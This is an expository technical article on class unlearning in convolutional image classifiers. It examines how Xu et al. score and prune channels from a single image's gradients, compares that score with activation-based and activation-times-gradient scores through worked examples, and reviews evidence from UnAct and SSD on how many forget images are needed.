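# Choosing channels to prune for class unlearning from one image's activations and gradients

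## Class unlearning and the role of channels in an image classifier

Class unlearning is the removal of a whole category from a trained image classifier. For example, the owner of a network that sorts photographs into ten classes may want it to stop recognising automobiles but sort everything else as well as before. Automobiles are then the forget class, and the other nine are the retained classes. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) formally divide the training set into D_f, which holds every image with the forget label, and D_r, which holds the rest. The edited model should behave as if it had been trained on D_r alone. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) separates this task from random-subset forgetting, which removes scattered images but keeps their classes in the model.

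*Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons a model's owner might want to remove a class: the training data may turn out to be outdated, low quality, biased or private. It also cites privacy and data laws in the European Union, California and China that strengthen people's right to have their data removed. This legal reason fits class unlearning best when each class is a person, as in face recognition, rather than a type of object such as automobiles. Deleting the images from the dataset is not enough, because it doesn't change the weights already trained on them.

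The most direct way to unlearn a class is to delete its images and retrain the model from scratch. The retrained model never trains on the forget class, so it can contain nothing learned from those images, and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) calls this baseline the "gold standard". Retraining takes a lot of compute, so people look for ways to edit the existing model instead. A retrained model still gives an answer when it is shown an image from the forget class. In an example from Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, a model retrained without automobiles mostly labels them "truck", the nearest class it has. To behave as if the class had never been there, an edited model must therefore make similar mistakes rather than give blank or random answers.

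### Measuring the distance to retraining

Forget accuracy, A_f, is the percentage of the forget class's test images that the model labels correctly. Retain accuracy, A_r, is the same percentage over the retained classes. Neither is worth much alone: a network that answers "truck" to every picture has a forget accuracy of zero and is useless. Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *UnAct*, combine the two into a distance to retraining, measured in percentage points:

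$$\Delta = |A_r - A_r^{\text{retrained}}| + |A_f - A_f^{\text{retrained}}|$$

In one of their cases, the forget class is household electrical devices in CIFAR-20, a collection of small photographs in 20 broad classes. The retrained model scored 86.18% on the retained classes and 0% on the devices, while the edited model scored 85.19% and 0.20%. The retain gap is 0.99 and the forget gap is 0.20, so Δ, their sum, is 1.19. An unedited model's Δ is much higher, averaging 89.50 over the five classes that Muizz and colleagues used for their main CIFAR-20 results.

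The two gaps count equally in the sum, although they represent very different numbers of images. With 500 test images per class, 0.20% of the device images is one image, while 0.99% of the images in the 19 retained classes is about 94. Retain accuracy is compared with that of the retrained model, not the original, because removing a class makes the remaining task slightly easier. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, the original models averaged 95.16% on the retained classes and the retrained ones 95.60%. Because the formula takes absolute values, exceeding the retrained model's accuracy also increases the gap.

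### How a convolutional network gets from pixels to a class

These methods work on convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, before transformers, a different design, largely replaced them. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) explain the basic layer in a Stanford lecture, *Image Classification with CNNs*, using a colour image 32 pixels high and 32 wide, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A filter is a block of weights, here 5 × 5 × 3, or 75 in all. The layer places the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath it, and adds up the products and a constant, the bias. This gives a single number, which is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. Sliding the filter across the whole image produces a 28 × 28 grid of these numbers, called a feature map, because a window five pixels wide fits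 into 28 positions along a side of 32. The filter together with its feature map is a channel.

A layer has many filters, and each produces one feature map. If a layer has six filters, each filter in the next layer must be six deep, because it takes in all six maps at once. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* gives an example with two input channels, where the filter's two slices give 19 and 37 at the first position and the output is their sum, 56. Every channel therefore feeds into every channel of the next layer, so removing one changes the input to all of them.

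Two operations usually follow the convolution. The first, batch normalisation, rescales and shifts each channel, turning the convolution's output z into w(z − μ)/σ + b. The mean μ and spread σ are recorded during training, and the scale w and shift b are learned. The second, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation.

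At the end of many networks, average pooling reduces each feature map to its mean. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that much of the unlearning literature uses, finishes with 512 channels and so describes any image by 512 numbers. A linear classifier turns these into one raw score per class, the logit. Zheng and colleagues write the logit of class k for image x as

$$z_k(x) = w_k^{\top}\phi(x) + b_k$$

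where φ(x) is the list of pooled numbers, w_k is a list of weights belonging to class k, and b_k is that class's own bias. The class with the highest logit is the prediction, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. For a channel in the last layer, then, the effect on a class is easy to read off: it is the channel's mean activation times one weight. A channel further back acts on the logit only through all the layers after it, and no single weight gives its effect.

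### What it means to prune a channel

Pruning a channel means removing its filter, so that its feature map disappears or is zero everywhere for every image. In practice, people often keep the filter and set its weights and bias to zero. In a network with batch normalisation, the scale and shift must also be set to zero. Otherwise, the formula above turns the filter's output of z = 0 into b − wμ/σ, a constant that can survive the ReLU and reach the next layer. ResNet-18 also has shortcuts that add each block's input to its output, and Muizz and colleagues note that a channel whose filter they had weakened still received signal through the shortcut.

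Pruning single weights is a finer operation than pruning channels. Each filter in ResNet-18's last convolutional layer has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights. Weight pruning might delete a few hundred of them and leave the filter's feature map somewhat altered, whereas channel pruning removes all 4,608. The scattered zeros left by weight pruning do not by themselves make the network smaller. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning* that removing whole channels makes the network thinner, and that general-purpose hardware and standard software libraries handle a thinner network well.

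Channel pruning is less precise than weight pruning. If a filter serves the forget class and three others, only weight pruning can in principle separate those uses. *UnAct* gives some idea of the difference in scale, though its channel method weakens channels instead of deleting them. On CIFAR-10, that method changed 4.80% of the network's weights, while Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which shrinks individual weights, changed 3.63%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 2.18% and 0.23%.

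### Why channels might be removable class by class

The design of a convolutional network does not assign channels to classes. Training may make some channels matter mainly to a few classes, but any claim that it does needs evidence.

Some of the evidence is visual. Filters in the first layer tend to pick out edges and contrasting colours, which any class can use, while deeper ones respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters. Wang and colleagues looked at the last of the thirteen convolutional layers in a version of VGG16 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Channel 52 responded to heads, whatever the animal. Channel 127 responded to text, which helps to identify airliners and digital watches, but only weakly to most pictures of cats and dogs. Each channel is useful for some classes and not others, but neither detects a single class. Removing channel 52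 to forget one breed of dog would probably make the classifier worse at recognising other animals, since they have heads too. A handful of pictures also shows only when a channel responds, and gives little evidence of how much the classifier depends on it.

Ablation directly tests whether a class depends on a channel by removing the channel and measuring the change in accuracy. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) did this with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which they had trained to classify 365 kinds of scene. They zeroed one channel (which they call a unit) at a time and remeasured accuracy on 200 validation images per class. One channel in the fifth convolutional layer responds to beds. Zeroing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on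 bedrooms.

The two results are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers that average by about 0.06 points, and youth hostels and bedrooms together would account for roughly half of the fall. Earlier work had found that a channel's selectivity for one class was a poor guide to its importance for overall accuracy, and had suggested that studying selective channels might mislead. Zhou and colleagues reproduced the finding and showed that it depends on averaging. When they looked at the worst-hit class instead, removing more selective channels did more damage. The bed channel was not unusual. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and more than half of the channels in the fifth layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed.

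A more informative experiment for unlearning removed channels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal hurt a given class most. Averaged over all classes, removing five channels lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random channels had almost no effect. A class therefore depends on a small group of channels that can be found, but removing ten is generally not enough to bring its accuracy to zero. The search also requires a new round of testing at every step, because it chooses each channel by measuring the damage to the class.

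Removing the waterfall channel also hurt recognition of fountains and hot springs, so the classes most like the forget class are most at risk. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) found both specialist and generalist units in a small fully connected network that reads handwritten digits. Removing one unit damaged mainly the digit 1, while removing another lowered accuracy by more than 80 points on each of four digits. Removing units in pairs did more damage than the sum of the two single removals, so a ranking that scores units one at a time can understate the effect of removing many together. The network had only 20 units in its first hidden layer, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a layer with 512 channels, but the interaction is a problem for any method that ranks channels this way. *Dive into Deep Learning* adds that training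 makes channels jointly useful, so a combination of channels, rather than any single one, may detect an edge.

### The procedure of Xu et al.

Measured ablation is slow because it tests every candidate channel separately. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Target-Level Machine Unlearning Based on Essential Graph*, replace it with a score computed from a single image. They mainly aim to remove a "target", meaning an object within an image, which is harder than removing a class. Given a photograph of a person and a bus, for example, the model should stop recognising the person but still recognise the bus. Deleting the whole photograph and retraining would remove the bus as well. Class unlearning is the simple case, in which each image has one label and each class counts as a target. They use this case for some of their tests, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.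 By "parameters" they typically mean all the weights of one channel.

To unlearn a class, the procedure first scores each channel in the last few convolutional layers by feeding in one image of the class and averaging the gradient of the class output over the channel's feature map. In each layer, a chosen top fraction of the channels by score counts as important for the class. The procedure then prunes these channels, except any that are also important for a retained class.

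In the "essential graph" of the title, the nodes are the important channels and the edges link those in neighbouring layers, although the pruning step uses only the values at the nodes. Wang and colleagues had already pruned channels to unlearn a class, and believed they were the first to do so, but they scored channels by average activations over many images and fine-tuned the network afterwards. Xu and colleagues also fine-tune, for one or five epochs, in the tests where they attack the edited classifier to see what it still reveals. On a dataset of faces, with attributes such as eyeglasses as targets, they built the graph in 33 to 123 seconds and pruned in at most 0.05 seconds, while retraining took about four and a half hours.

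## Computing a channel's importance from one image

The scoring step needs the trained model, the label of a class and one convolutional layer. Xu and colleagues pick a single image of the class and run it through the network, which gives a feature map for every channel in the layer. This is the forward pass. The backward pass starts from the network's output for the class, works back to the layer, and computes a gradient at each position of each feature map. The gradient is the rate at which the class output would change if the activation at that position changed. If it is 0.3, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.003. A channel's gradient score, α, is the average of these gradients over its feature map:

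$$\alpha^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial Y_t}{\partial f^k_{(i,j)}}$$

Here f is the feature map of channel k, i and j index its rows and columns, Z is the number of positions in the map, and Y_t is the output for class t. For a 4 × 4 map, α is the mean of 16 gradients.

The formula comes from *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a way to draw a heat map over a picture showing which parts led a classifier to its answer. Xu and colleagues chose it for convenience and mention others that would also work, such as Score-CAM, which masks the image with each feature map in turn and records the resulting class score.

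If α is positive, more activation in the channel raises the class output, and if it is negative, more activation lowers it. Xu and colleagues sort the scores from large to small without taking absolute values, so a channel with an α of −0.9 ranks below one with an α of 0. This suits unlearning, because deleting a channel with a negative α would raise the class output. In one test, they prune the channels with the smallest α as a "non-important" comparison, but by this ordering those are the channels that most strongly lower the class output, not irrelevant ones. The sign of each gradient seems to matter less for heat maps, which only have to locate the object and aren't used to decide what to delete. When Selvaraju and colleagues switched to absolute gradients, their localization error fell slightly, from 59.65% to 58.19%.

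Scoring takes far less compute than retraining. Xu and colleagues estimate that a backward pass takes no more than five times the compute of a forward pass, so scoring one class takes the equivalent of about six forward passes. They count a separate backward pass for each layer searched, but one is enough because it goes through all the late layers. Sparing the retained classes requires scoring every class, which takes the equivalent of about 60 forward passes for CIFAR-10 and 600 for CIFAR-100. By the same arithmetic, retraining on nine CIFAR-10 classes for 100 epochs takes the equivalent of about 27 million forward passes.

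### What the gradient leaves out

The formula for α uses only gradients. Activations affect α indirectly, by changing those gradients. For example, a ReLU passes the gradient back where its input is positive and blocks it where its input is negative, so gradients can flow through different paths for different images. But two channels with the same gradients get the same α, even if one is barely active and the other is very active.

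Grad-CAM's heat map does include the activations. Selvaraju and colleagues multiply each feature map A by its α, add up the results and set negative values to zero:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^k A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM describes α as a "partial linearization" of the network after the layer, meaning it approximates everything downstream by one multiplier per channel. A channel's contribution to the class score therefore depends on both this multiplier and the channel's activation.

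Xu and colleagues defend using α alone by arguing that α represents the importance of a feature map and that the channel's weights determine the feature map, so α must also represent the importance of the weights. The first premise is weak because α measures how sensitive the class output is to the feature map, and that output can be very sensitive to a channel that contributes nothing to the current prediction. Xu and colleagues computed the products of α and the feature maps for one of their figures, but they still used α to decide which channels were important.

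Averaging over positions loses information too. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) points out that the average hides rescaling and sign changes within a feature map. Suppose a 2 × 2 map has gradients of 1 across the top row and −1 across the bottom row, so its α is 0. But if the activations are 3 across the top and 0 across the bottom, multiplying gradient by activation at each position and adding the results gives a total contribution of 6. This can happen in any layer where the class output depends on where a pattern appears as well as how strong it is.

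### Four scores for the same channel

There are other ways besides α to score a channel on one image. The simplest is to use its mean activation, which needs only a forward pass. Another is to remove the channel and measure the drop in the class output. *Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) does this instead of using Grad-CAM's gradients. Cai (2025) notes in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that this takes one forward pass per channel and is typically hundreds of times slower than using gradients.

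The remaining score multiplies activation by gradient. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, where the aim was to make networks smaller and faster. They wanted to estimate how much the loss C, the error that training minimises, would change if a feature map h became zero. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the network as a straight line near its current state, gives

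$$C(h=0) \approx C(h) - \frac{\partial C}{\partial h}\,h$$

The estimated change is therefore the gradient times the activation. For a whole feature map, Molchanov and colleagues average these products over positions and take the absolute value. They ignore the sign because they want the network to keep working as before, so they avoid deleting channels that change the loss a lot in either direction. For unlearning, the natural version uses the class output instead of the loss and keeps the sign.

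| Score | What it averages or measures | Passes for one image and 512 channels |
|---|---|---|
| α | gradient at each position | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Mean activation | activation at each position | 1 forward |
| Activation × gradient | product of the two at each position | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Measured drop | fall in the class output without the channel | 513 forward |

Computing activation times gradient takes practically the same amount of work as computing α from the gradients alone, since the forward pass has already produced the feature maps.

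Molchanov and colleagues also tested how well the quickly computed scores predict the measured effect of removing a channel. They trained VGG-16 to distinguish 200 bird species, removed each of its 4,224 channels in turn and recorded the change in loss. They then compared the ranking by change in loss with the ranking from each score, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over the layers, the correlation was 0.73 for activation times gradient, 0.56 for mean activation and 0.27 for the size of the filter's weights. On AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the gap between the first two was much larger, with 0.58 for activation times gradient and 0.09 for mean activation.

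The advantage varied by layer. In VGG-16's first layer, activation times gradient scored 0.95 and mean activation 0.65, but in the last of its thirteen convolutional layers both scored 0.77. Since class unlearning edits the late layers, mean activation may be a better guide there than the overall figures suggest. The experiment is limited as evidence on unlearning because it measured the absolute change in loss over all the classes together, not the effect on one class. It also didn't test the gradient alone, and Xu and colleagues compared α only with random selection and with the lowest-ranked channels, so neither experiment shows how much accuracy α loses by leaving out the activations.

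Raw gradient scores also have different scales in different layers, which is a problem when ranking the channels of all the layers in a single list. When Molchanov and colleagues did this, the correlation for activation times gradient was only 0.14, and it rose to 0.73 after they rescaled the scores within each layer. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking each layer separately.

Lv, Sun and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *FGP*, another method for shrinking networks, that neither feature maps nor gradients alone accurately measure a channel's importance. They score channels with Grad-CAM-style heat maps that combine the two, then keep the channels that support every class and delete those useful only to particular classes. A class-unlearning method would also look for class-specific channels to delete, but to make the network forget a class rather than to shrink it.

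### The last layer, worked by hand

In one common design, α has a simple closed form. Suppose the feature maps of the last layer go straight into average pooling and a linear classifier. Each channel then adds to the logit its mean activation times w, the classifier's weight for that channel and class t. Raising the activation at one position by a small amount raises the channel's mean by 1/Z of that amount, and the logit by w/Z of it. The gradient is therefore w/Z at every position, and so is the average:

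$$\alpha^k = \frac{w_t^k}{Z}$$

Selvaraju and colleagues derive this result up to the constant factor 1/Z, which makes no difference to a heat map, and Cai also notes that the gradients in this layer are identical across a feature map. The formula doesn't depend on the image, so a photograph of an automobile, a photograph of a cat and a blank square all give the same α for the class "automobile". Anyone with access to the model could rank the channels from the classifier's weights without running the model.

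The true logit drop is simply that product of mean activation and class weight. Because the logit is a linear function of the feature maps, activation times gradient is exact here: added up over the positions, it equals the drop. Take four channels with 2 × 2 maps, so that Z = 4:

| Channel | Mean activation | Class weight | α | Activation × gradient | Logit drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.4 |
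| 2 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.450 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking the channels by α gives the order 1, 4, 3, 2. Ranking them by mean activation gives 2, 3, 1, 4. Logit drop and activation times gradient both give 3, 1, 2, 4. Channel 4 ranks second by α because its class weight is large, but removing it changes nothing because it is inactive on this image.

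The four channels contribute 2.2 to the logit. Pruning the top two by α, channels 1 and 4, removes 0.4, or 18% of the total. Pruning the top two by mean activation, channels 2 and 3, removes 1.8, or 82%. The best pair, channels 3 and 1, would remove 1.9. Mean activation does well here only because its top two include channel 3. It ranks channel 2 first, but that channel contributes just 0.3, and if its class weight were −0.1 instead of 0.1, pruning it would raise the logit.

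A trained network probably has few channels like channel 4 that are silent on every image of the class. With the usual loss, each training image of class t raises the class's weight for a channel in proportion to how active the channel is, and images of other classes lower it in the same way. A large positive weight therefore suggests that the channel was active on many of the class's training images. It may still be silent on a particular image. For example, a channel that responds to headlights would be silent on a car seen from the side. α still picks up the headlight channel in that case, while a drop measured on the side view alone misses it. The closed form doesn't hold in earlier layers, so α may differ between images there.

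### If the class output is a probability

Xu and colleagues define Y_t as the output probability of the class, whereas Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the logit. This can change the ranking. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the gradient passes through softmax. For the last layer described above, their result gives

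$$\alpha^k = \frac{p_t}{Z}\left(w_t^k - \sum_i p_i\, w_i^k\right)$$

where p_i is the probability that the model gives to class i. The score now depends on how far the weight for class t exceeds the average weight over all classes, with likelier classes counting for more. The image matters again, because it determines the probabilities. If the model half mistakes an automobile for a truck, α mostly compares the automobile's weights with the truck's, and if it half mistakes it for a ship, with the ship's.

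Suppose the four channels also feed one rival class, with weights of 1.9, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.0. With two classes, the formula reduces to a positive constant times the difference between a channel's two weights. The differences are 0.1, 0.3, 1.3 and 0.8, so the channels now rank 3, 4, 2, 1. Channel 1 falls from first to last because its weight for the rival class is almost as large as its weight for the target class. Channel 4 is still second despite being silent, because the formula doesn't include its activation.

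The drop in one class's logit is an imperfect measure of a channel's importance because the prediction depends on the margin between that logit and the rival class's. Removing channel 2 lowers the first class's logit by 0.3 and raises the rival's by 0.6, so the margin shrinks by 0.9. Removing channel 1 lowers both logits by about the same amount, so the margin shrinks by only 0.02.

Another weakness of logit gradients is that they can change while the probabilities stay the same. This happens when the same amount is added to every logit and that amount depends on the activations. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering a classifier. The altered network made the same predictions, but Grad-CAM's heat maps were badly distorted when it used logits and stayed the same when it used probabilities. In the four-channel example, adding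 2 to both classes' weights for channel 2 would raise its α from 0.025 to 0.525 and move it to the top of the logit ranking, without changing any prediction.

Ordinary training limits this problem, so a deliberately altered network is a worst case. Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Any amount shared by all the classes' weights for a channel doesn't affect the probabilities, so the loss doesn't restore it and it gradually shrinks toward zero.

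A drawback of using probabilities is that their gradient is close to zero when the model is nearly certain. For this reason, Lerma and Lucas suggest that Grad-CAM may do better with logits, although they generally favour probabilities. Small gradients affect a ranking of channels less than a heat map, because multiplying every score by the same small positive number keeps the order. The ranking is distorted only when the scores are so small that rounding errors matter. For choosing channels to prune, the probability therefore seems better than the logit in principle, unless the model is almost completely certain about the image.

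### Batch normalisation, shortcuts and ReLU

ResNet-18 does end with average pooling and a linear classifier, but its last convolution doesn't feed them directly. The output first goes through batch normalisation, then the network adds the shortcut and applies a ReLU. Xu and colleagues define the feature map as the output of the convolution itself, and in one ResNet-18 experiment they score the last convolutional layer. If the class output is a logit, working back through these steps gives

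$$\alpha^k = \frac{w_t^k}{Z}\, g_k\, q_k$$

where g_k is the channel's batch-normalisation scale divided by the spread recorded in training, and q_k is the share of positions at which the final ReLU is open.

The factor q_k makes α depend on the image again. If a channel's output is zero everywhere after the ReLU, q_k and α are both 0, so the silent channel 4 now ranks below every channel with a positive score. Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient after the ReLU, so a silent channel can still get a high α in their version. A silent channel's score therefore depends on whether the code takes the gradient before or after the ReLU. Even with the gradient taken before the ReLU, silent channels can still be selected when the top fraction is large, because a score of 0 beats every negative score.

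The ReLU reflects only where a channel is active, not how strongly. Suppose channel 1 has a mean activation of 0.2. If only one of the four positions is active, with an activation of 0.8, then q is 0.25 and α is 0.125. If all four positions have an activation of 0.2, then q is 1 and α is 0.5. The channel contributes 0.4 to the logit in both cases. With g equal to 1 and channels 2 and 3 active everywhere, the channel ranking matches the order of the logit drops in the first case, but channel 1 ranks first again in the second.

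The factor g_k makes α depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling a filter's weights and bias doubles both its output and the spread that batch normalisation records. The two changes cancel, so the network behaves as before, but g_k and α are halved. Activation times gradient doesn't have this problem, because the activation doubles when the gradient halves.

The shortcut can even give α the wrong sign. Suppose that, at some position, the convolution and batch normalisation give −1 and the shortcut gives 2. The sum is 1, so the ReLU passes it through, and the gradient is positive if the class weight and g are positive. Pruning the filter leaves only the shortcut's 2, which raises the class's logit. Activation times gradient has the right sign here if one measures the activation after batch normalisation, where it is −1.

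No such short formula exists for earlier layers. AlexNet and VGG have fully connected layers after the last convolution, which can give each position its own weight, so the gradients within one feature map can differ even in the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their heat maps located objects progressively worse in earlier layers. This evidence is indirect because it concerns heat maps, but it suggests treating α with more caution in the earlier of the layers that Xu and colleagues search.

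### Scoring by activation, and where it fails

UnAct (Muizz et al.) uses activations and needs no backward pass. It runs the available images of the forget class through the network, ranks the channels in the late layers by mean activation, and multiplies the weights into and out of the top few per cent by a factor between 0 and 1. It repeats this on the weakened network for up to 20 rounds to reach channels that earlier rounds missed.

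On ResNet-18, Muizz and colleagues take the activation after the last ReLU and average it over positions and images. The classifier receives this same number from the channel, but the score omits the class weight, which is all that α contains in the simple design above. A channel that is very active for every class would therefore rank high. *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* (2025) deals with this by ranking channels by the difference between their activation on the forget class and on the other classes. Even without such a comparison, UnAct came within 0.08 points of the retrained model on CIFAR-10, likely because training leaves the channels most active on a class with large weights for it.

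The same idea failed on a transformer. Muizz and colleagues tried it on ViT-B/16, which cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and processes them through a stack of blocks. They scored the hidden neurons in the last four blocks instead of channels. When they ranked these neurons by the positive part of their activation, the edited model's distance to retraining, Δ, was 95.41, only slightly below the unedited model's 98.11.

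Ranking by the signed mean activation also left the class almost intact. These neurons can have negative outputs, and most of the late ones do on average. When the method weakens a negative neuron, the neuron's output moves towards zero and its score rises, so the next round selects it again. Counting only positive activations avoids this loop but still failed, so the loop can't be the whole explanation.

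Muizz and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to how a neuron reaches the classifier. A channel in ResNet-18's last block has its own place in the list of numbers that the classifier reads. A neuron in ViT-B/16 instead adds a whole vector to a running total that all the blocks share, and its activation determines only the length of that vector. Whether the vector raises or lowers the class's logit depends on its direction. They therefore replaced the activation with an estimate of the neuron's contribution to the logit:

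$$s_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \frac{a_j(x)\,(w_j \cdot u_c)}{r(x)}$$

Here n is the number of forget images, a_j(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, w_j is the vector of its outgoing weights, u_c is the direction that raises the logit of class c, and r(x) is the scale by which the network divides the final running total. The dot product of w_j and u_c is large when the neuron raises the class's logit and negative when it lowers it. With this score, Δ fell to 11.49.

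The new score is a form of activation times gradient, where the gradient is the rate at which the logit changes with the neuron, holding r(x) fixed and ignoring the neuron's effects on later blocks. It can be computed from the weights and the forward pass, without a backward pass. Muizz and colleagues chose the settings for each score separately, using one class, before running all five, which makes it less likely that poor settings explain the gap. The test covers only one transformer and one dataset, and the edited model still lost about 6.5 points of retain accuracy compared with retraining. Even so, a difference of 84 points in Δ is strong evidence that activation alone can be the wrong score when a unit doesn't feed the classifier directly.

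## Whether one image can stand for the whole class

Scoring channels on one image makes sense only if other images of the class would give much the same ranking. Xu and colleagues assert that the influence of a layer's channels has a similar distribution for any two images with the same label. By "distribution" they mean the split of the layer into important and unimportant channels. If they are right, any photograph of an automobile can be used to score the channels for the automobile class.

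They base this on three earlier ablation studies, including those by Zhou and colleagues and by Meyes and colleagues. These two measured how removing a channel changes accuracy over many images of a class, but didn't test whether the channels rank alike for two single images. A class average can hide large differences between images. For example, when Zhou and colleagues removed the bed channel, the network began to misclassify only about a quarter of the youth hostel photographs. It either still recognised the rest or had never recognised them. The bed channel might rank high for a photograph of a dormitory but not for one of the hostel's entrance.

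### The tiger cat and boxer comparison

Xu and colleagues also ran their own test on a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet. They picked two random photographs of tiger cats and two of boxer dogs, and computed α for the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer, layer4.1.conv2. For each photograph they marked the top 20% of channels, about 102, as important. They then multiplied each feature map by its α, drew the results in a 22 × 22 grid with every channel in a fixed place, and compared the grids by eye. The important channels were almost the same for both photographs of each animal, but differed between cats and dogs, with some overlap.

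Four images from two classes are weak evidence, and Xu and colleagues don't report how many channels the images shared. Two random sets of 102 channels out of 512 would share about 20. Two sets that shared 80 might look nearly identical in a grid of 484 tiny pictures, even though each had 22 channels the other lacked. The grid also leaves out the last 28 channels.

The choice of layer is a bigger problem. If the class output is a logit, the only part of α in this layer that depends on the image is the share of positions where the final ReLU is active. Two tiger cat photographs would therefore give similar rankings largely because both rankings use the weights for the tiger cat class. Comparing a cat with a dog doesn't separate the effect of the photograph from that of the weights, because it changes both the photograph and the class output. A better control would compute the tiger cat's α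 on a photograph of a boxer. If that ranking also matched those from the cats, the agreement would come mostly from the weights and would not be evidence that one cat photograph represents the others.

The procedure also prunes earlier layers, and most of Xu and colleagues' tests search at least the last five. Gradients in earlier layers pass through more ReLUs, so the rankings may agree less there. The cat and dog comparison doesn't cover those layers. The pruning tests are indirect evidence that one image can be enough, since pruning by a ranking that suited only that image would probably have left much of the class recognisable. But Xu and colleagues don't report repeating a test with a different image, so they may have been lucky with the image they chose.

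### What happens as the number of images grows

The best later evidence comes from UnAct, which repeatedly weakens the channels most active on the forget class. Muizz and colleagues ran it on anywhere from one image to the whole class, and measured how well each edited model had forgotten the whole class. They used five forget classes per dataset and kept the settings they had chosen with all the images. They tested SSD and its label-free variant, LFSSD, in the same way. The table gives the average distance to retraining, Δ, on ResNet-18.

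| Forget images | UnAct, CIFAR-10 | UnAct, CIFAR-20 | UnAct, CIFAR-100 | SSD, CIFAR-10 | LFSSD, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.72 | 7.50 | 12.19 | 91.85 | 84.34 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 1.37 | 89.85 | 67.07 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 1.24 | 77.02 | 39.40 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 1.22 | 85.35 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 1.16 | 33.76 | 0.09 |
| Whole class | 0.08 | 0.79 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

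With one image, UnAct removes 98%, 92% and 85% of the unedited models' Δ, which is 93.72, 89.50 and 81.39 on the three datasets. With five images, it is within about a quarter of a point of its whole-class result on every dataset, and more images help little.

With one image, the method finds some of the right channels but not all of them, and the error that remains is mostly incomplete forgetting. UnAct's retain accuracy never fell more than 2.45 points below the retrained model's in the 125 ResNet-18 runs. On CIFAR-100, roughly 10 of the 12.19 points must therefore be forget accuracy, which means the edited model still recognises about one in ten images of a class it should have forgotten.

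Each class in CIFAR-20 combines five narrower classes from CIFAR-100, so an image of a lamp has to represent all household electrical devices, including telephones and televisions. Five random images cover on average only 3.4 of the five narrower classes, yet they work as well as the full set of 2,500, probably because the narrower classes share many of the channels that matter.

CIFAR-100's classes are already narrow, so its higher one-image error needs another explanation, which may partly be the settings. On CIFAR-100, UnAct weakens the top 10% of channels only once. On the other two datasets, it weakens the top 1% in each of 20 rounds, so later rounds can make up for a poor first ranking.

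Muizz and colleagues averaged the one-image results over only five classes per dataset and used a single random seed throughout. These averages therefore don't show how much the result would vary with a different image of the same class, which is what someone relying on one image most needs to know.

UnAct ranks channels by activation, so its results apply to α only by analogy. In the last layer, α may be more stable than activation, because the class weights don't change from image to image. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, and α may vary more in earlier layers, which UnAct leaves unchanged on ResNet-18. Xu and colleagues also rank and prune the channels only once, so no later round can correct for a poor image.

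Muizz and colleagues come closest to testing a gradient score when they rank neurons in the transformer ViT-B/16 by their estimated contribution to the class logit. Using five images gave a Δ of 12.63, compared with 11.49 for the whole class. However, their ranking score also includes activation, and ViT-B/16 is not a convolutional network.

### Why SSD collapses with few images

SSD uses gradients, so its failure in the table might seem to be a warning about α. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, measure a weight's importance by the square of the loss gradient with respect to that weight, averaged over a set of images. They compute this once over the whole training set, giving I_D, and once over the forget images, giving I_f. A weight shrinks if I_f exceeds a chosen multiple m of I_D:

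$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\left(\frac{\lambda I_{D,i}}{I_{f,i}},\,1\right)\theta_i \quad \text{if } I_{f,i} > m\,I_{D,i}$$

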